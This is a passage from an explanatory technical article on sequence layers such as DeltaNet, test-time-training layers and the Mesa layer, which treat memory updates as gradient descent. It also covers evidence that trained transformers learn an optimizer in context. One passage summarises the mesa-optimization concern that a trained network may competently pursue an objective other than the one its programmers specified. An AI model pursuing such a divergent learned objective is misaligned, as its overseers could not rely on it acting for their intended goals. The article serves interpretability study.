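# Built-in and learned optimization in sequence models

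## Memory, learning and two training loops in sequence models

A sequence model is a neural network that reads items in order and produces an output at each position. In a language model, the items are tokens (words or pieces of words) and each output is a prediction of the next token. Good prediction depends on information from earlier in the text, which the network's sequence layers carry forward. The transformer, the standard design, uses softmax attention, which keeps a record of every earlier token. Some newer layers, including DeltaNet, test-time-training (TTT) layers and the Mesa layer, instead keep a fixed-size memory and update it at each token with a learning step. This is usually one step of gradient descent, the method engineers also use to train neural networks.

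The designers of these layers wrote a gradient descent step into the equations. The equations give the form of the step, but ordinary training sets the weights that determine what the layer stores and under which address, so what remains unexplained may lie in those weights. By comparison, the equations of softmax transformers contain no learning step, yet some of these models compute something very close to one after training on synthetic tasks.

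### Keys, values and queries

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, describe any sequence layer as a state, a rule for updating the state at each token and a rule for reading an output from it. What enters and leaves the state is usually a set of three vectors. The layer takes the vector x_t that represents token t and multiplies it by three learned matrices:

k_t = W_K x_t,  v_t = W_V x_t,  q_t = W_Q x_t

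The key k_t is the address the layer writes to, the value v_t is the content it writes there, and the query q_t is the address it reads from.

*Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) tests several language models on a task that illustrates the roles of keys, values and queries. The prompt contains a small dictionary with entries such as "cherry=steel" and "mango=wood", followed by a question about the value of mango. One way to answer is to store a value that encodes "wood" under a key that encodes "mango", and then produce a matching query at the end of the prompt. The layer's equations do not guarantee this. "Mango" and "wood" are separate tokens, but a layer computes a key and its value from the vector at a single position. Training therefore has to find weights that make an earlier part of the network combine information from the neighbouring tokens (token binding).

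Softmax attention keeps every past key and value. Its output is a weighted average of the values,

o_t = Σ_{j≤t} a_{tj} v_j,  where a_{tj} = exp(q_t·k_j/√d) / Σ_{l≤t} exp(q_t·k_l/√d)

and d is the number of entries in a key. The weights are positive and sum to one, and the exponential favours the best-matching keys. The price is that token number t needs t comparisons, so the total work grows with the square of the sequence length, and the stored list of keys and values grows with every token.

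Linear attention, in its simplest form, drops the exponential and the normalization. The output is then Σ (q_t·k_j) v_j, which is the same as (Σ v_j k_j^T) q_t. The sum in brackets no longer involves the query. The layer can therefore keep that sum as a single matrix S_t, its state, and discard the individual pairs:

S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^T,  o_t = S_t q_t

Each token's change to the state is called a write. The state is also called fast weights, because the layer multiplies by S_t as it would by an ordinary weight matrix, but S_t changes within a sequence. With keys and values of 128 entries each, S_t holds 16,384 numbers regardless of how many tokens the layer has processed.

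Because the memory has a fixed size, stored pairs can interfere with each other. *Linear Attention Architectures* (Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues, 2026) calls this interference the central failure that later variants try to repair. Suppose that values are single numbers, and that a layer stores 5 under the key (1, 0) and then 10 under the key (0.6, 0.8). Both keys have length one, and their dot product is 0.6. A read at the first key returns 5 + 0.6 × 10 = 11, when it should return 5. Softmax attention on the same two pairs always returns something between 5 and 10, and a query that points the same way as the first key but is ten times as long returns about 5.3. Linear attention cannot sharpen its reads this way. It can avoid interference only if the keys are at right angles to each other, and a space of d dimensions has room for only d such keys.

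The state in this example is the row (11, 8). The row (5, 8.75) is the same size and returns 5 and 10 without error, so the problem is how linear attention computes its state. Finding a better state is a regression problem, where the goal is a function m with m(k_i) ≈ v_i for every key-value pair so far. *Switching Linear Attention* and the earlier paper *Test-time regression* (2025) both sort sequence layers by how they solve this problem. Linear attention is a crude approximation to the least-squares solution, and DeltaNet takes gradient steps towards that solution. Softmax attention fits the scheme as a smoother that averages stored values whose keys are near the query. Because the scheme is broad enough to cover all three, it cannot by itself explain what any one of them does in a trained model.

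### Gradient descent on a linear map

Gradient descent lowers an error by repeatedly moving a parameter a short way against the slope of that error. Take one parameter w, an input x = 2 and a target y = 6, with the error L(w) = ½(wx − y)². The slope is (wx − y)x, and the update is

w ← w − η(wx − y)x

where η is the step size. Starting from w = 0 with η = 0.1, the slope is −12 and w moves to 1.2. The next step takes it to 1.92, and further steps approach the solution, w = 3. Each step multiplies the remaining gap between prediction and target by 1 − ηx², here 0.6. With η = 0.25 that factor is zero and a single step lands on the answer. With η above 0.5 the gap grows at every step.

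For a linear map the parameter is a matrix W, the input x and target y are vectors, and the squared error is L(W) = ½‖Wx − y‖². Its gradient is the matrix (Wx − y)x^T, so the update becomes

W ← W − η(Wx − y)x^T

The delta rule, the update inside DeltaNet, is this step with the key as input and the value as target.

As before, the step shrinks the error on the input x by the factor 1 − η‖x‖². It also changes the map's output for any other input x′ by −η(Wx − y)(x·x′). This change is zero if x′ is orthogonal to x. Otherwise, the output for x′ changes whether or not that reduces its error. A gradient step on one pair can therefore increase the error on another, by an amount that depends on the dot product between their keys. W_K and the input the layer receives from the rest of the network determine these dot products, and the update rule has no influence over them.

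### The inner loop and the outer loop

A network that contains such layers has two nested learning processes, which Sun and colleagues call the inner loop and the outer loop. The inner loop updates the layer's state as the layer reads one sequence. The outer loop is the ordinary training of the network's weights across many sequences.

| | Inner loop | Outer loop |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The state S_t | W_K, W_V, W_Q, any weights that compute the step size, and the rest of the network |
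| When | At every token, including when people use the finished model | During training only |
| Source of the update | The inner loss, for example ½‖S k_t − v_t‖² | The error in predicting the next token |
| What persists | Nothing: the state starts again with each new sequence | The trained weights |

The network computes new keys, values and queries from each token, using weights that the outer loop has set. Neither loop adjusts the keys, values or queries directly. The same is true of the step size β_t in layers that compute one for each token.

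The projection matrices are constant in the inner loop, where they define the problem that the state has to solve. The outer loop trains them along with the model's other parameters by differentiating through the inner updates, which means taking gradients of gradients. Sun and colleagues used the outer loop to select the state's task from a family of possible ones, based only on how well it improved next-token prediction, rather than designing a task by hand, such as reconstructing each token from a corrupted version.

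The designers therefore choose the form of the inner objective, a squared error between a prediction and a target, while training determines which vectors serve as inputs and which as targets. The keys and values that the outer loop learns need not form a task that a person would recognise as sensible.

### In-context learning and mesa-optimizers

In-context learning is a trained model's ability to pick up a task from its input, with no change to its weights. For example, a language model given a few English words with their French translations, followed by a new English word, can often supply the French. This ability can appear even when no one explicitly trained the model for it, according to *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023).

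The term "in-context learning" describes a behaviour without specifying its mechanism. Earlier work traced some in-context learning in shallow transformers to induction heads, pairs of attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. Von Oswald and colleagues proposed a different mechanism for their synthetic tasks, in which several attention layers together fit a small linear model to the context by gradient-based steps. A built-in inner loop is another possible mechanism, but a network that has one does not necessarily use it for a given task, because it usually has other layers through which the information could pass.

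Von Oswald and colleagues call an optimizer that arises through training a "mesa-optimizer", a term they took from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). That paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a space of possibilities for those that score well on an objective represented explicitly within the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because only its designer ran a search. When a training process, called the base optimizer, produces a network that is itself an optimizer, that network is a mesa-optimizer. "Mesa" is Greek for "below" and is the counterpart of "meta". The network's own objective, the mesa-objective, is whichever objective happened to work in training, and it can differ from the one its programmers specified. Hubinger and colleagues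 were concerned about safety, because a network could competently pursue such an objective in situations where it leads to bad results.

The mesa-optimizers in the transformer experiments only fit a predictor to a sequence and do not plan. On a fair reading, they still meet the 2019 definition, since Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimizers because they search through parameters. How explicitly such a network represents its objective is more debatable, because a gradient step on a squared error uses the difference between prediction and target but does not require computing the value of the loss.

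The 2019 paper also distinguished built-in from learned optimizers in a footnote. It described one planning system, TreeQN, as an optimizer by design and another, Universal Planning Networks, as having built-in gradient descent, and observed that a network might acquire similar procedures through training alone. DeltaNet's optimizer is built in, and von Oswald and colleagues describe the model as "hardwired" to take one gradient step per time point. The Mesa layer's optimizer is also built in, despite the layer's name. The same team designed it to solve a least-squares problem in one step, and they hypothesize that trained transformers approach the solution to the same problem over many layers.

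### What an explanation has to supply

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, contrast it with behavioural study, which looks only at inputs and outputs. Researchers usually produce a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that together account for some behaviour. The field has no agreed formal definition of a mechanistic description, as *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) points out, but researchers can test a proposed description by checking whether it predicts how the network behaves. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make this check the last of three steps, after taking the network apart and proposing what each part does. They complain that researchers have often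 skipped it and presented hypotheses as conclusions.

Researchers do much of this checking by intervening on the model. In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on "the capital of Italy is", records an internal vector, and inserts it while the model processes "the capital of France is". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the vector carries information that differs between the prompts and affects the answer. The method cannot detect information the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. In ablation, a researcher removes a component's output, typically by setting it to zero, and measures what the model can no longer do.

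Knowing a network's equations has never been enough to pass such tests. The formula for softmax attention is short and public, yet Sharkey and colleagues recount that when a small transformer learned addition modulo a fixed number, researchers understood its strategy, which was based on Fourier transforms, only in retrospect. A delta-rule layer gives investigators a better start because its update can already be read as a correction to a stored association. Sharkey and colleagues recommend testing interpretability methods on toy networks with hand-written weights, where the right answer is known. A delta-rule layer partly resembles such a network because people wrote its update rule, although its weights come from training. But to predict whether a model will answer "wood" or "steel" in the dictionary task, one needs to know what the layer's keys and values encode, not just that it performs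 gradient descent.

The question is practical because these layers now run in widely available models. A hybrid language model interleaves linear-attention layers with a smaller number of softmax layers, which saves memory and time on long inputs while keeping exact access to some of the past. Qwen's model card for the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 lists 60 layers in 15 groups, each with three Gated DeltaNet layers (the delta rule plus a forget gate) and one attention layer. Kimi Linear follows a similar plan with a variant named Kimi Delta Attention. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model cuts the store of past keys and values by up to 75% and generates text up to six times as fast at a context of a million tokens. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, its successor Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses Kimi Delta Attention in 69 of its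 93 layers, and the K3.1 Pro weights of November 2026 keep all 69. In such models, most of the sequence layers carry out a built-in learning step on every token a user types. The tools for examining these layers are less developed. Barez and colleagues note that researchers developed interpretability methods mostly on transformers, and list among the open questions how recurrent states store information and how to trace cause and effect from one state update to the next.

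## How an optimizer is written into a layer

The update rules in these layers are older than the layers. In 1960 Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published an error-correcting rule, known in signal processing as least mean squares, for adjusting a linear model one example at a time. In 1991 and 1992 Jürgen Schmidhuber described fast weight programmers, in which a slow network learns by gradient descent to rewrite the weights of a fast one. The slow network does this by adding outer products to the fast weights (the outer product v k^T is the matrix of every product of an entry of v with an entry of k). Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) showed in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* that linear attention is the same computation, apart from normalization. They then replaced its additive write with a version of Widrow and Hoff's correction to create DeltaNet. Their training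 algorithm had to process tokens in order, which kept DeltaNet small until *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed how to compute the same updates in parallel.

### Linear attention as a gradient step

To derive a layer as an optimizer, a designer picks a model to serve as the state, an inner loss, and a procedure for lowering that loss. For linear attention the model is a matrix S, the procedure is one gradient step per token, and the loss is the negative dot product between the value and the state's prediction of it:

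ℓ_t(S) = −v_t^T S k_t

The entry of S in row i and column j adds −v_i S_ij k_j to this loss, where v_i and k_j are single entries of the value and the key. The gradient is therefore the matrix −v_t k_t^T, and a step of size β_t against it gives

S_t = S_{t-1} + β_t v_t k_t^T

With β_t = 1 this is linear attention's write.

The gradient does not depend on the state S, so the layer makes the same write whether or not S already holds the pair. If a sequence contains the same pair twice and the key has length one, querying the state with that key returns 2v instead of v. The loss also has no minimum, because any state that lowers it can be scaled up to lower it further. Linear attention is therefore an optimizer only in a weak sense, since its steps do not approach a solution. Yang and colleagues give the constant gradient as an intuitive reason why linear attention recalls stored pairs less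 well than DeltaNet.

Sun and colleagues proved that linear attention also follows from a squared-error loss, provided that the state starts at zero and the layer takes every gradient at that starting state rather than at the current one. A zero state predicts zero, so the error is −v_t and the gradient is again −v_t k_t^T. The update rule alone therefore doesn't determine which of the two losses the layer is descending.

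We can compare the rules using the two earlier keys, k_1 = (1, 0) and k_2 = (0.6, 0.8), with values v_1 = 1 and v_2 = 0, a state that starts at zero, and β = 1 throughout. Linear attention's first write makes the state (1, 0). The second write adds 0 × k_2, so the state doesn't change. The final state returns the correct 1 for k_1, but it returns 0.6 for k_2 instead of the stored 0.

### The delta rule

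DeltaNet's inner loss is the squared error ℓ_t(S) = ½‖S k_t − v_t‖², and its write is the gradient step for a linear map given earlier, taken at the current state:

S_t = S_{t-1} − β_t (S_{t-1} k_t − v_t) k_t^T

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in S_{t-1} gives the more common form, S_t = S_{t-1}(I − β_t k_t k_t^T) + β_t v_t k_t^T. The first term removes part of what the state held under the key k_t, and the second writes the new value v_t there.

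When the key has length one, the earlier factor of 1 − η‖x‖² becomes 1 − β_t, so a write shrinks the error on the current pair to (1 − β_t) times its old size:

S_t k_t − v_t = (1 − β_t)(S_{t-1} k_t − v_t)

When β_t = 0, the state does not change. When β_t = 0.5, the error halves, so the squared error falls to a quarter of its previous value. When β_t = 1, the new value completely replaces the old one. In Schlag and colleagues' design, the layer computes β_t from the token as σ(w_β·x_t), where w_β is a learned vector and σ is the sigmoid, whose output lies between 0 and 1.

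In the example, the first write again gives (1, 0). At the second write, the state predicts 0.6 for k_2, so the error is 0.6 and the layer subtracts 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) from the state, leaving (0.64, −0.48). A read at k_2 now returns 0.384 − 0.384 = 0, the correct value. A read at k_1 returns 0.64, down from 1 before the second write, so the delta rule's correction for the new pair has introduced an error in the old one.

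No smaller change would have repaired it. *Test-time regression* identifies the step β_t = 1/‖k_t‖², which is β_t = 1 for a unit key, with a projection method that Kaczmarz published in 1937. Among all states that return exactly v_t for k_t, the method picks the one closest to the old state. Smaller steps have a similar reading. Suppose a layer chooses S_t to minimize

½‖S − S_{t-1}‖² + (δ/2)‖S k_t − v_t‖²

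where the first term penalizes any change to the state and δ sets the weight of the error. The exact solution is a delta-rule write with step size δ/(1 + δ‖k_t‖²). The designers of Longhorn, another recurrent layer, derived their update this way. For unit keys, any β_t between 0 and 1 corresponds to some δ, so a single gradient step on one problem and the full solution of another are the same formula.

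The rule also has a form without the old state. Starting from zero, the state is always a sum Σ u_i k_i^T, as in linear attention, but with corrected values u_i in place of the v_i:

u_t = β_t (v_t − Σ_{i<t} u_i (k_i·k_t))

In the example, u_1 = 1 and u_2 = −0.6. What a token writes therefore depends on every earlier token, through the dot products between their keys and its own. Yang and colleagues used this form to avoid storing a full state matrix for every token. Because the update is linear in S, a run of tokens together multiplies the incoming state by one matrix and adds another. Their algorithm computes both matrices exactly for a whole chunk of tokens at once.

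Stability depends on the matrix I − β_t k_t k_t^T, which multiplies the old state. It scales the part of the state along the key by 1 − β_t‖k_t‖² and leaves the d − 1 directions perpendicular to the key unchanged. If β_t‖k_t‖² were above 2, the part along the key would grow in magnitude at each such write. Schlag and colleagues keep the scaling factor between 0 and 1 by making the entries of each key positive and dividing them by their sum. Yang and colleagues instead divide each key by its Euclidean length, so when β_t = 1 the matrix is the projection above, which erases the part of the state along the key and keeps the rest. This choice also improved language-modelling results.

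### Forget gates

The delta rule can erase only along the current key, so a layer needs at least d writes to clear a state that holds d independent directions. This is slow when a text changes subject and most of the stored content becomes useless at once.

A forget gate α_t, which the layer computes from the token and keeps between 0 and 1, scales the whole state down before the write. For linear attention the gate fits into the same derivation. von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, add the penalty ((1 − α_t)/2β_t)‖S‖² to the negative dot product, and one gradient step then gives

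S_t = α_t S_{t-1} + β_t v_t k_t^T

Mamba-2, a widely used recurrent layer, has essentially this update. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, put the gate into the delta rule:

S_t = α_t S_{t-1}(I − β_t k_t k_t^T) + β_t v_t k_t^T

The layer first shrinks the state and then corrects what the shrunken state returns for k_t. With α_t = 1 this is the delta rule, and with α_t near 0 a single token erases almost all of the earlier state. In the example, a gate of 0.5 at the second token would give the state (0.32, −0.24). This state still returns 0 for k_2, but the read at k_1 falls to 0.32 because the gate shrinks everything in the state, useful or not. Hiding one key-value pair in a long text tests both halves of the design. With repetitive filler, DeltaNet found 98.8% of the pairs at 8,000 tokens and Mamba-2 found 30.4%. With real essays as filler, DeltaNet found 18.6%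 at 4,000 tokens and Gated DeltaNet found 92.2%.

The gate in Gated DeltaNet has been described as weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights slightly at each training step. The match is close but not exact, because ordinary weight decay computes the error from the state before shrinking it, whereas Gated DeltaNet computes it afterwards. According to *Test-time regression*, the two become identical only after changing the step size and rescaling the values by α_t.

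Later designs move further from gradient descent. Kimi Delta Attention gives each entry of the key its own forget gate, then takes an ordinary delta-rule step from the decayed state. Gated DeltaNet-2, which Cerruti and colleagues set out in the same notation, also separates erasing from writing. It multiplies the key elementwise by a vector of erase gates before reading the old value, but still writes along the original key. If the erase gates differ from one another, the layer reads in one direction and writes in another. The update's formula is still public and exact, but it is generally not the gradient of any loss.

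### Mini-batches and small networks as state

Test-time-training layers keep the squared error and generalize the other two ingredients. The first change concerns when the layer computes its gradients. In the delta rule each gradient depends on the state that the previous token left behind. Sun and colleagues group tokens into mini-batches of 16 and take all the gradients in a group at the state W_s that the layer had on entering it:

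W_t = W_s − Σ_{j=s+1}^{t} η_j ∇ℓ_j(W_s)

Here W corresponds to S, and η_j to β_j. The hardware can compute the 16 gradients in parallel, but each is computed without the corrections from the others. If both pairs of the example fall into one mini-batch that starts from zero, the second gradient is taken at a state that predicts 0 for k_2, so the error there is zero. The final state is (1, 0), the same as for linear attention. With a linear state that starts at zero, the layer therefore ranges from the delta rule, when each batch is one token, to linear attention, when one batch spans the whole sequence. Sun and colleagues measured better predictions with smaller batches, but the computation was slower.

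The second change is to the model. TTT-Linear predicts a value with x + LN(Wx), where x is the key and LN is layer normalization, which rescales a vector to a standard mean and spread. Loo, Tumma and colleagues (2026) note in *ParaTTT* that a purely linear state with squared error and one token per step would be exactly DeltaNet. TTT-Linear differs from DeltaNet in its normalization, added input, mini-batches and starting point. Ordinary training sets the initial state W_0, so the layer has a nonzero memory before it reads the first token. The step size is again a learned function of the token, capped at 1 for TTT-Linear and 0.1 for TTT-MLP.

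In TTT-MLP the state is a two-layer network with a hidden layer four times as wide as its input. Leaving out the normalization and the added input, its prediction is f(k) = W_2 σ(W_1 k), where σ now stands for a smooth nonlinear function applied to each entry. Write h = σ(W_1 k) for the hidden vector and e = f(k) − v for the error. The two gradients are

∇W_2 = e h^T

∇W_1 = (W_2^T e ⊙ σ′(W_1 k)) k^T

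where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and σ′ is the slope of σ. The update to W_2 has the form of a delta-rule write, except that the address is the hidden vector h instead of the key. The update to W_1 changes which hidden vector each key leads to. A write can therefore move the addresses of pairs that the layer stored earlier, and no dot product between two keys is enough to calculate the damage. The simple (1 − β) rule for the current pair is gone as well, because the prediction is no longer a linear function of the state.

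The nonlinearity also prevents the exact parallel computation that works for DeltaNet. Mini-batches are one way around this, but they use stale gradients. Loo and colleagues instead guess the gradients of the hidden layer for all tokens, compute the states these would produce, use those states to calculate better gradients, and repeat. The exact token-by-token updates are a fixed point of this procedure, meaning that it would leave them unchanged. They proved that a two-layer version converges under certain conditions. With two rounds on 4,000 tokens, the procedure matched the accuracy of TTT-MLP's mini-batches and evaluated the updates 32 times as fast. Their model runs a finite number of rounds when it reads a prompt but applies the exact updates when it generates text, so the optimizer differs slightly between the two.

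### Solving the least-squares problem exactly

All the layers so far learn from the latest token or the latest few. The Mesa layer instead looks for the matrix Φ that best fits every pair so far:

minimize ½ Σ_{i≤t} ‖v_i − Φ k_i‖² + ½ Tr(Φ Λ Φ^T)

The second term is a regularizer, a penalty that keeps the entries of Φ small. Λ is a diagonal matrix of positive learned numbers, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Setting the gradient to zero gives Φ(H_t + Λ) = G_t, and so

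Φ_t = G_t (H_t + Λ)^{-1},  where G_t = Σ v_i k_i^T and H_t = Σ k_i k_i^T

G_t is the state of linear attention. H_t records how the keys overlap, and its inverse undoes the interference that this overlap causes. The layer doesn't have to keep the individual pairs, because the solution depends only on the two sums.

In the example, G = (1, 0), and H has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). Without a regularizer, the solution is (1, −0.75), which returns 1 for k_1 and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for k_2.

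| Rule | Final state | Read at k_1 (stored: 1) | Read at k_2 (stored: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 |
| Delta rule | (0.64, −0.48) | 0.64 | 0 |
| Delta rule, both pairs presented twice | (0.87, −0.65) | 0.87 | 0 |
| Least squares with regularizer 0.1 | (0.87, −0.56) | 0.87 | 0.07 |
| Least squares without regularizer | (1, −0.75) | 1 | 0 |

Each further pass through the two pairs multiplies the delta rule's remaining error at k_1 by 0.36, so the rule would eventually reach the least-squares answer. But a text rarely repeats its facts this way, and the Mesa layer reaches that answer in one pass.

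von Oswald and colleagues first computed the solution by recursive least squares, a classical method that updates the inverse instead of recalculating it. Write R_t for (H_t + Λ)^{-1}. When a key arrives,

R_t = R_{t-1} − (R_{t-1} k_t)(R_{t-1} k_t)^T / (1 + k_t^T R_{t-1} k_t)

Φ_t = Φ_{t-1} + (v_t − Φ_{t-1} k_t)(R_t k_t)^T

The second line is the delta rule with R_t k_t in place of β_t k_t. The layer computes the same kind of error but writes the correction in a different direction. In the unregularized example, the error at the second token is 0.6 for both rules. The delta rule writes its correction along (0.6, 0.8), which has a component along k_1. Recursive least squares writes along (0, 1.25), which is at right angles to k_1, so the value stored for k_1 doesn't change.

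The method runs strictly token by token and becomes numerically unstable with a forget gate, so MesaNet drops it. Forgetting shrinks the old part of H_t + Λ, including the regularizer, so the inverse grows without limit in any direction that receives no new keys.

MesaNet keeps G_t and H_t themselves as its state, applies the same forget gate to both, and leaves the regularizer fixed. Both sums are then ordinary gated linear attention updates, which hardware handles well. For each query the layer solves the equation

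(H_t + Λ) q* = q_t

and outputs G_t q*. The solver is the conjugate gradient method, which improves a guess for q* in a series of steps, each needing one multiplication by H_t. In the example, solving for the query k_2 without a regularizer gives q* = (0, 1.25), and linear attention's state (1, 0) correctly returns 0 for it. If the layer took no solver steps, it would reduce to gated linear attention.

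This arrangement moves the optimization from the write to the read. MesaNet's writes are purely additive, and the fitted matrix Φ_t never appears in the computation. Training used 30 solver steps per query. When the solver could instead stop at a set tolerance, the average fell to about nine with no loss in performance. The number varied between heads (the parallel copies of the layer, each with its own keys and values) because it depends on how the keys overlap.

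### What one can know before training

A reader can learn a good deal about an untrained model from the code of a layer such as DeltaNet. Each token changes each head's state by a single outer product, along the direction of its key. With unit keys and β_t between 0 and 1, no write amplifies old content. The formula given earlier for a gradient step's effect on other inputs also applies, with keys as the inputs. A forget gate also multiplies the old content by α_t, an effect that is equally clear from the code. A reader can learn less from the code of TTT-MLP, because the gradient formula is just as explicit but the effect on older pairs depends on the current weights of both layers.

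These statements hold for all keys, values and gates, so they contain no information about any particular ones. The results in the example depended on a single number, the dot product of 0.6 between the two keys. If it had been zero, all three rules would have stored both pairs perfectly. If the keys had been identical, linear attention would have returned 1 for the shared key, the delta rule would have returned 0, and the Mesa layer, with negligible regularization and no forgetting, would have returned 0.5.

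The right answer depends on what the vectors represent. If the values record whether a door is open, and someone has since closed it, the delta rule's 0 is correct and the "optimal" 0.5 is not. If they are two noisy measurements of the same quantity, 0.5 is the better estimate. The code doesn't determine which case applies, because W_K, W_V and the weights behind β_t are set during training.

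## How an optimizer nobody programmed is found in a trained transformer

With a softmax transformer, unlike with DeltaNet, even the update rule is unknown. To show that such a network learns by gradient descent as it reads, an investigator has to establish five things:

- the training pairs, meaning the inputs and targets that the network assembles from its context
- the loss that it lowers on those pairs
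- the update that lowers the loss
- the step size, and any starting guess
- that the network's predictions depend on this computation and do not merely agree with it

The most detailed attempt to find such an optimizer comes from two papers by one group. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on regression problems contained in the prompt. The group's later study of mesa-optimization moved to next-token prediction. In both papers, the researchers chose weights by hand that make attention carry out gradient descent, trained a network from random weights, and compared the two.

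### Attention weights that take a gradient step

The next-token study uses sequences of vectors in which each observation s_{t+1} is a matrix W* times the previous observation s_t, plus noise. Every sequence has a new random W*, so a network cannot memorize the matrix and has to estimate it from the context. The natural estimate is the matrix Φ that minimizes

L_t(Φ) = ½ Σ_{j=2}^{t} ‖s_j − Φ s_{j−1}‖²

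Here the training pairs are consecutive observations. The paper's Proposition 1 gives weights with which one linear attention layer takes one gradient step on this loss. It assumes tokens with three parts, (Φ_0 s_t, s_t, s_{t−1}): the prediction of a starting matrix Φ_0, the current observation and the previous one. The projections then only have to select and subtract:

k_j = s_{j−1},  q_t = s_t,  v_j = η(s_j − Φ_0 s_{j−1})

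Each value v_j is the step size times the starting matrix's error on one pair. The layer's output, Σ v_j (k_j·q_t), equals −η∇L_t(Φ_0) s_t. Adding this output to the first part of the token gives the updated matrix's prediction, (Φ_0 − η∇L_t(Φ_0)) s_t.

Suppose the observations are single numbers, Φ_0 is zero, and the sequence is 8, 4, 2. The training pairs are (8, 4) and (4, 2), and the query is 2. The layer outputs η(4×8×2 + 2×4×2) = 80η, so a step size of 1/80 gives the correct next number, 1. On the sequence 4, 2, 1, the same step size gives 0.125 instead of 0.5, because the weights fix a single step size while the ideal one depends on the sequence.

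When Φ_0 is zero, this is the equivalence from the previous section, which holds for any keys and values, including useless ones. Proposition 1 adds specific keys and values that make the step a sensible regression for this task. So for a single linear layer, the experimental question is whether training produces those keys and values.

With several layers, the obvious plan is to repeat the construction. But each position in a next-token model sees only earlier tokens, and under this restriction the repeated layers give a biased algorithm that should be slower than ordinary gradient descent. Proposition 2 uses the layers differently. The regularized least-squares prediction requires the vector h = (H + I/λ)^{-1} s_t, where H = Σ s_{j−1} s_{j−1}^T records how the inputs overlap and λ sets the regularizer. This is the equation that MesaNet solves for each query. In the transformer construction,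 each layer improves a guess for h, in the simplest version by

h ← h + α(s_t − (H + I/λ)h)

A last layer then takes one gradient step with h in place of the query. Without a regularizer, with α = 0.01 and a first guess of zero, the predictions for the sequence 8, 4, 2 are 0.8, 0.96 and 0.992 after one, two and three improvements. For the sequence 4, 2, 1 they are 0.1, 0.18 and 0.244, approaching 0.5. More layers therefore make up for a poorly suited step size. Multiplying by this approximate inverse is called preconditioning.

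### What the trained networks compute

In most of the regression experiments, a prompt contained ten examples of a hidden linear rule, followed by a test input. Each input had ten numbers, and each example's input and target were combined in one token. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on these prompts and compared it with the hand-built layer, whose step size they had tuned over 10,000 tasks. The two layers made almost identical predictions.

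Different algorithms can make the same predictions, so the researchers ran three more checks on the one-layer model. To test the weights as well as the output, they averaged the trained weights with the hand-built ones after correcting for scale, and the resulting layer performed as well as either. On inputs larger than any in training, where the step size is too big, the trained and hand-built layers deteriorated in the same way. When the researchers applied the trained layer repeatedly, which its training had never required, its loss fell just as it did under repeated gradient steps with the same damping.

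Deeper linear networks did better than the same number of plain gradient steps, but a variant the researchers named GD++ matched them. Besides taking gradient steps, GD++ multiplies the inputs by I − γXX^T, where the columns of X are the inputs, which reduces the differences in scale between directions in the data. To match a five-layer network, the researchers had to fit a separate step size and γ for each layer. Averaging the weights after the same simple correction now raised the loss.

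In the next-token study, a single linear layer again converged to the construction once von Oswald and colleagues fitted both η and Φ_0. In deep linear networks, the products of the trained weight matrices consisted of blocks, each close to a multiple of the identity matrix. The researchers compressed these networks by replacing each block with its average diagonal value, which cut the parameters per head from 3,200 to 16. Networks with weights halfway between the compressed and trained values lost almost no accuracy, so most of the detail in the trained weights was unnecessary. But the compressed formula was convoluted, and the researchers could not connect it exactly to Proposition 2.

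Linear probes are linear maps trained to read a chosen quantity from a network's internal vectors. One probe was trained to read the next observation, which should become easier as the optimization proceeds, and another to read the preconditioned input h. Both became more accurate in later layers and with longer contexts, in the linear networks and in full softmax transformers. Proposition 2 predicts this, although a probe can succeed by reading information that later layers ignore.

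The full transformers received one observation per token, so they had to assemble the training pairs themselves. After training, a probe could read the previous observation almost perfectly from the first layer's output, but older observations were much harder to read. The first layer's attention went almost entirely to the current and previous tokens. In some tasks, each observation revealed only part of the system's state, and a good prediction needed several past observations. In those tasks, the probe could read about four past observations.

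To test the later layers, the researchers replaced one softmax layer at a time with a linear attention layer trained to reproduce its outputs. When the observations had enough dimensions, replacing any layer after the first hardly changed the loss. Replacing the first layer did much more damage, which fits its job of copying neighbouring tokens, because copying requires sharply focused attention. Since this experiment changes the network and measures the effect, it gives stronger evidence than a probe would that the later layers work in a nearly linear way, but it does not identify which algorithm they run.

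As context length grew, three-layer and seven-layer softmax transformers improved almost exactly as three and seven steps of the algorithm in Proposition 2 did. The researchers had tuned the algorithm's settings for the lowest error, not for agreement with the transformers, which makes the match more convincing. They also built a two-layer hybrid, with a softmax layer to form the pairs and a Mesa layer to solve the least-squares problem. It beat the seven-layer transformer on fully observed, partially observed and nonlinear systems. The theory predicts this, but the result mainly shows that least squares suits these tasks, because a better solver would win even if the softmax transformer used some other method.

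An error pattern in the next-token models is stronger evidence of a learned optimizer. Von Oswald and colleagues gave these models a prompt of the form x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, and so on, where each y belongs to the x before it. A network that binds every pair of neighbours also learns from meaningless pairs such as (y_1, x_2) and (y_2, x_3). As the models read more examples, their error rose before it fell. A least-squares solver given the same overlapping pairs showed the same initial rise. The models did considerably better when the researchers trained a separator token to place between the examples. Large language models also sometimes get worse before they improve, and the researchers suggest that such spurious pairs are one cause.

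### Regression or retrieval

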